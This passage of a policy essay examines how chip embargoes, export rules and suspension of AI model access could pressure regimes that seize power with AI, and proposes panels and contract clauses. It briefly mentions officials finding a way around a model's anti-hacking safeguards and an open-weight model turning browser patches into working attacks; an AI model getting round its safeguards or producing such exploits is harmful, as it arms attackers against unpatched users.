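Embargoes also have loopholes. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in foreign data centres (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology*, 2026). Washington took four years to close that loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for overseas data centres that use these chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms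 embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. Washington could apply the same rule to a new regime's companies by adding their country to the arms embargo list.

### Electricity, minerals and repairs

Data centres need constant power, so a country that imports electricity from a hostile neighbour could lose much of its computing capacity within hours if the neighbour cut the supply. Stocks of imported fuel would last longer. But a regime could keep its data centres running and leave households without power. Energy sanctions would then mostly hurt the population, as the trade ban did in Niger. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* also points out that installed solar panels work for 25 to 30 years and that foreign governments cannot cut off the sunlight they run on.

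China has roughly 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, which are needed for chips, data centres and the motors in many drones, and it has already restricted exports. A refusal to sell would delay new equipment but would not stop machines already in use. Only China could impose this measure, so it could not be used against a coup leader in Beijing, and democracies could not count on China to use it elsewhere.

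Spare parts matter more for drones and robots than for chips in racks, because drones and robots crash and wear out as they move. Without new parts, a regime could strip some machines to repair others, so its force would shrink gradually.

Software can fail much faster. A product that needs regular authorisation from its maker stops working when the maker withholds it. One that runs offline keeps working but no longer gets security fixes, which is increasingly dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which a freely available Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Foreign intelligence services could use the same method against a regime whose software was months out of date.

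### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was disabling both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

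The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. In the same period, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

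The episode showed that Washington could cut the whole world off from leading American models within hours, using powers it already had, though it did not aim this order at any foreign government. The episode is much weaker evidence of how much pressure a cutoff would exert. Axios reported that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities, but Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that few institutions depended on the two models. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week, and only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5.

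The order also cut off all users, including Americans. To cut off only one regime, a supplier would have to know which accounts served that regime's army and police, including accounts held through front companies. The November chip rule already requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and suppliers of AI models could make similar checks.

### Regimes that rent their AI

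If a coup leader's government relied on American AI models for planning and surveillance, a similar order could disable both on the first day, while officers were still deciding whom to obey. None of the embargoes described earlier worked that fast. Hosting the models locally would give little legal protection because, as Abdillahi explains, US export law generally applies to the technology and the company wherever the server is.

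Soldiers could still seize a data center. Egan reports that the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year under a deal announced in May 2025, and that it plans a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Anyone who took power in a country with such a site would control the chips, regardless of US law. They might also obtain the models, unless the supplier could lock or erase them remotely.

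Open-weight models are harder to withhold. Their developers publish the model's parameters, so a plotter can download a copy before the coup and no supplier can take it back. Estimates of how far these models trail the leaders vary:

- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and six to seven months in hacking skills.
- A British government institute puts the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
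- *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth.

When leading models gain a capability that a ruler needs, an open-weight model will probably offer it within about ten months. After that, cutting off the leading models would achieve little unless the regime also lacked chips, as many recent juntas would. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year, but a few such cards could not serve a whole government.

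Another supplier might step in, as Russia did for Niger after the sanctions ended. Axios reported in June that China was getting closer to having a rival to Mythos. Abdillahi warns African governments that moving from American to Chinese suppliers replaces one foreign dependence with another. A junta might accept that if China did not demand elections.

Each cutoff also gives customers a reason to prepare for the next one. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad. Abdillahi attributes the end of those controls to open-source alternatives, joint European pressure and commercial demand. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage alternative supply chains. If the United States interrupts service to friendly countries over ordinary disputes, it will have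 less to withhold when a coup happens.

### Regimes that build the leading systems

In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025.

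If someone seized power illegally in the United States, the new ruler could put pressure on the country's allies faster than they could put pressure on the regime. The Netherlands could stop sending chipmaking machines, Taiwan chips, and South Korea memory, but the chips already installed would keep working, and the ruler could take over the factories that TSMC and Micron run in the United States. The ruler could also repeat the June 2026 order against any ally the same day, and extend it to the cloud services that the ally's banks and hospitals use.

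Fear of retaliation would make it hard for allies to act together. Suppose an ally gains 3 if it joins sanctions and enough others join too, but loses 10 if the others hold back and it faces retaliation alone. Staying out is worth 0. With p as the chance that enough others join, joining is worthwhile when

3p − 10(1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be above 77%. If the ally had its own computing reserves and a tested way to run essential services without American companies, retaliation might cost it only 4. The threshold would then fall to 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show why allies would have to prepare before a coup.

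The ruler would have good reason to threaten a few exposed allies before a coalition formed. But the allies would have reason to wait, since American courts, officials and soldiers might stop the coup themselves. In the meantime, they could refuse to recognise the ruler. This needs no new technology and might influence undecided officers, though it too could bring retaliation.

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China could together add to the pressure on an American ruler by withholding chips, chipmaking machines and refined rare earths. But Taiwan relies on the United States to help deter a Chinese attack, and China might prefer to offer to recognize the ruler in return for American concessions over Taiwan.

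Threatening to withhold advanced chips could do little to deter a coup in China, because the United States already restricts their sale there. Outsiders could offer to relax the controls if the coup leader stepped down, but the military reasons for the controls would probably remain. China could also retaliate by halting rare earth exports.

Nuclear weapons practically rule out an invasion to reverse a coup in the United States, China or Russia. The r in the inequality therefore comes almost entirely from opponents at home. Nuclear weapons also protect other nuclear powers from conquest by an AI-backed ruler. They do much less to stop economic coercion, since no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a suspended cloud contract.

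That balance would last only as long as rivals trusted their own arsenals to survive a first strike. If they feared that the ruler's AI could soon find their submarines or disable their command systems, they would have a reason to sabotage its data centres while they still could. An attack might delay the regime's weapons, but it could also start a nuclear war and rally the country behind the ruler.

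### Designing a response in advance

Existing proposals mostly concern access to AI or the pace of its development, not coups, but some would be useful here. Just Security suggests agreements modelled on the International Energy Agency. Industrial countries created the agency after the 1973 oil crisis, and its members hold emergency reserves and respond jointly to shortages. By guaranteeing members access, an AI equivalent would reduce the risk of a cutoff and make allies less afraid of retaliation. But it would also guarantee service to a member whose government had just been overthrown, so it would need an exception for coups.

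Abdillahi wants African governments to bargain as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies, for a formal role in decisions about restoring access. The same bloc could negotiate in advance when suppliers should suspend service.

Governments could agree on two sets of facts that would trigger a response to an AI-enabled coup. The first would concern control of force and could expose a covert seizure of power. It might include whether one person commands most autonomous weapons or someone has removed software that blocks illegal orders. The second would concern the constitution, such as whether a leader has ignored a final court ruling or stayed in office after a term ended, and could expose a seizure presented as legal.

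Either set alone would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a panel reviews 200 governments a year, and one is undergoing an AI-enabled coup. A test that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. If both tests were this accurate and their errors were unrelated, requiring both would reduce the total to about 1.3 alarms a year, 62% of them real. But the panel would then miss 19% of real coups instead of 10%.

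Some lawful arrangements would look suspicious too. The US president already has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so supporters of a rule against control by one person would have to explain why other weapons are different. A finding on weapons alone should therefore lead to an inspection, and a cutoff should follow only if there is also a finding on the other criterion. Armies are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, but governments could agree to treat withdrawal from an inspection regime as a warning sign.

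### Who decides, and what suppliers and governments then do

Heads of state are poor judges of one another, as the African Union's silence on term limits shows. Section 7008 also sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has occurred. A standing panel of judges and engineers could avoid both problems if several governments appointed its members for fixed terms and it had to publish a reasoned decision within, say, 14 days. Suppliers could give the panel evidence. Anthropic, for example, already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

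The panel's decision would have little effect unless suppliers had already agreed to act on it. Their contracts could require them to suspend service to the military and police after a finding by the panel, while continuing to serve hospitals, water systems and aid agencies. Governments might refuse this clause and choose a Chinese or open-weight model instead. The clause would therefore work best if the main suppliers adopted it together and their products were clearly better than the alternatives.

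Companies have begun to discuss similar commitments for other purposes. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each developer commit not to cross agreed limits on model strength until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that the proposed measure of strength leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A coup clause could have a similar flaw if plotters learned to avoid meeting the criteria that trigger it.

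Recognition rules would determine who counts as the supplier's customer after a coup. The African Union announced in advance that it would stop recognising Yahya Jammeh on the day his term ended, and contracts could likewise set a date when the supplier stops recognising a leader. Suspending armed machines would be safer than letting a foreign company transfer control of them to an ousted president, who might be a prisoner giving orders under threat. After a covert seizure, there might be no ousted leader, and recognition would have to wait for a credible election or a decision by a court that was still independent.

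### The danger of abuse

A government that can switch off another country's AI over a coup could also do so over a trade dispute. The June 2026 order is a warning because it came without notice, detailed evidence or any means of appeal. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A decision to cut off AI that could disable a foreign state should require at least the same safeguards.

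Governments could require that any emergency suspension lapse after 30 days unless the panel confirmed it, and that the supplier's home state pay compensation if the panel found no coup. But each safeguard also helps a real coup leader, who might need only a few weeks to install other models. A sensible compromise would be to suspend military services quickly but briefly, and require much stronger evidence to extend the suspension. Even a brief suspension made in error could be serious if the country was at war.

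The mechanism for remote suspension would be a target, because hackers could use it to disarm a lawful government just before a coup, and a foreign enemy could do so before an invasion. Some governments would reasonably refuse to buy weapons that contained it.

These safeguards would also fail if the coup happened in the supplier's own country. Someone who seized power in the United States could ignore the panel, order companies to restore service to friendly juntas, and cut off governments that objected. Storing copies of leading models in several allied countries would reduce that power, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. The allies would also need enough chips of their own to run the models.
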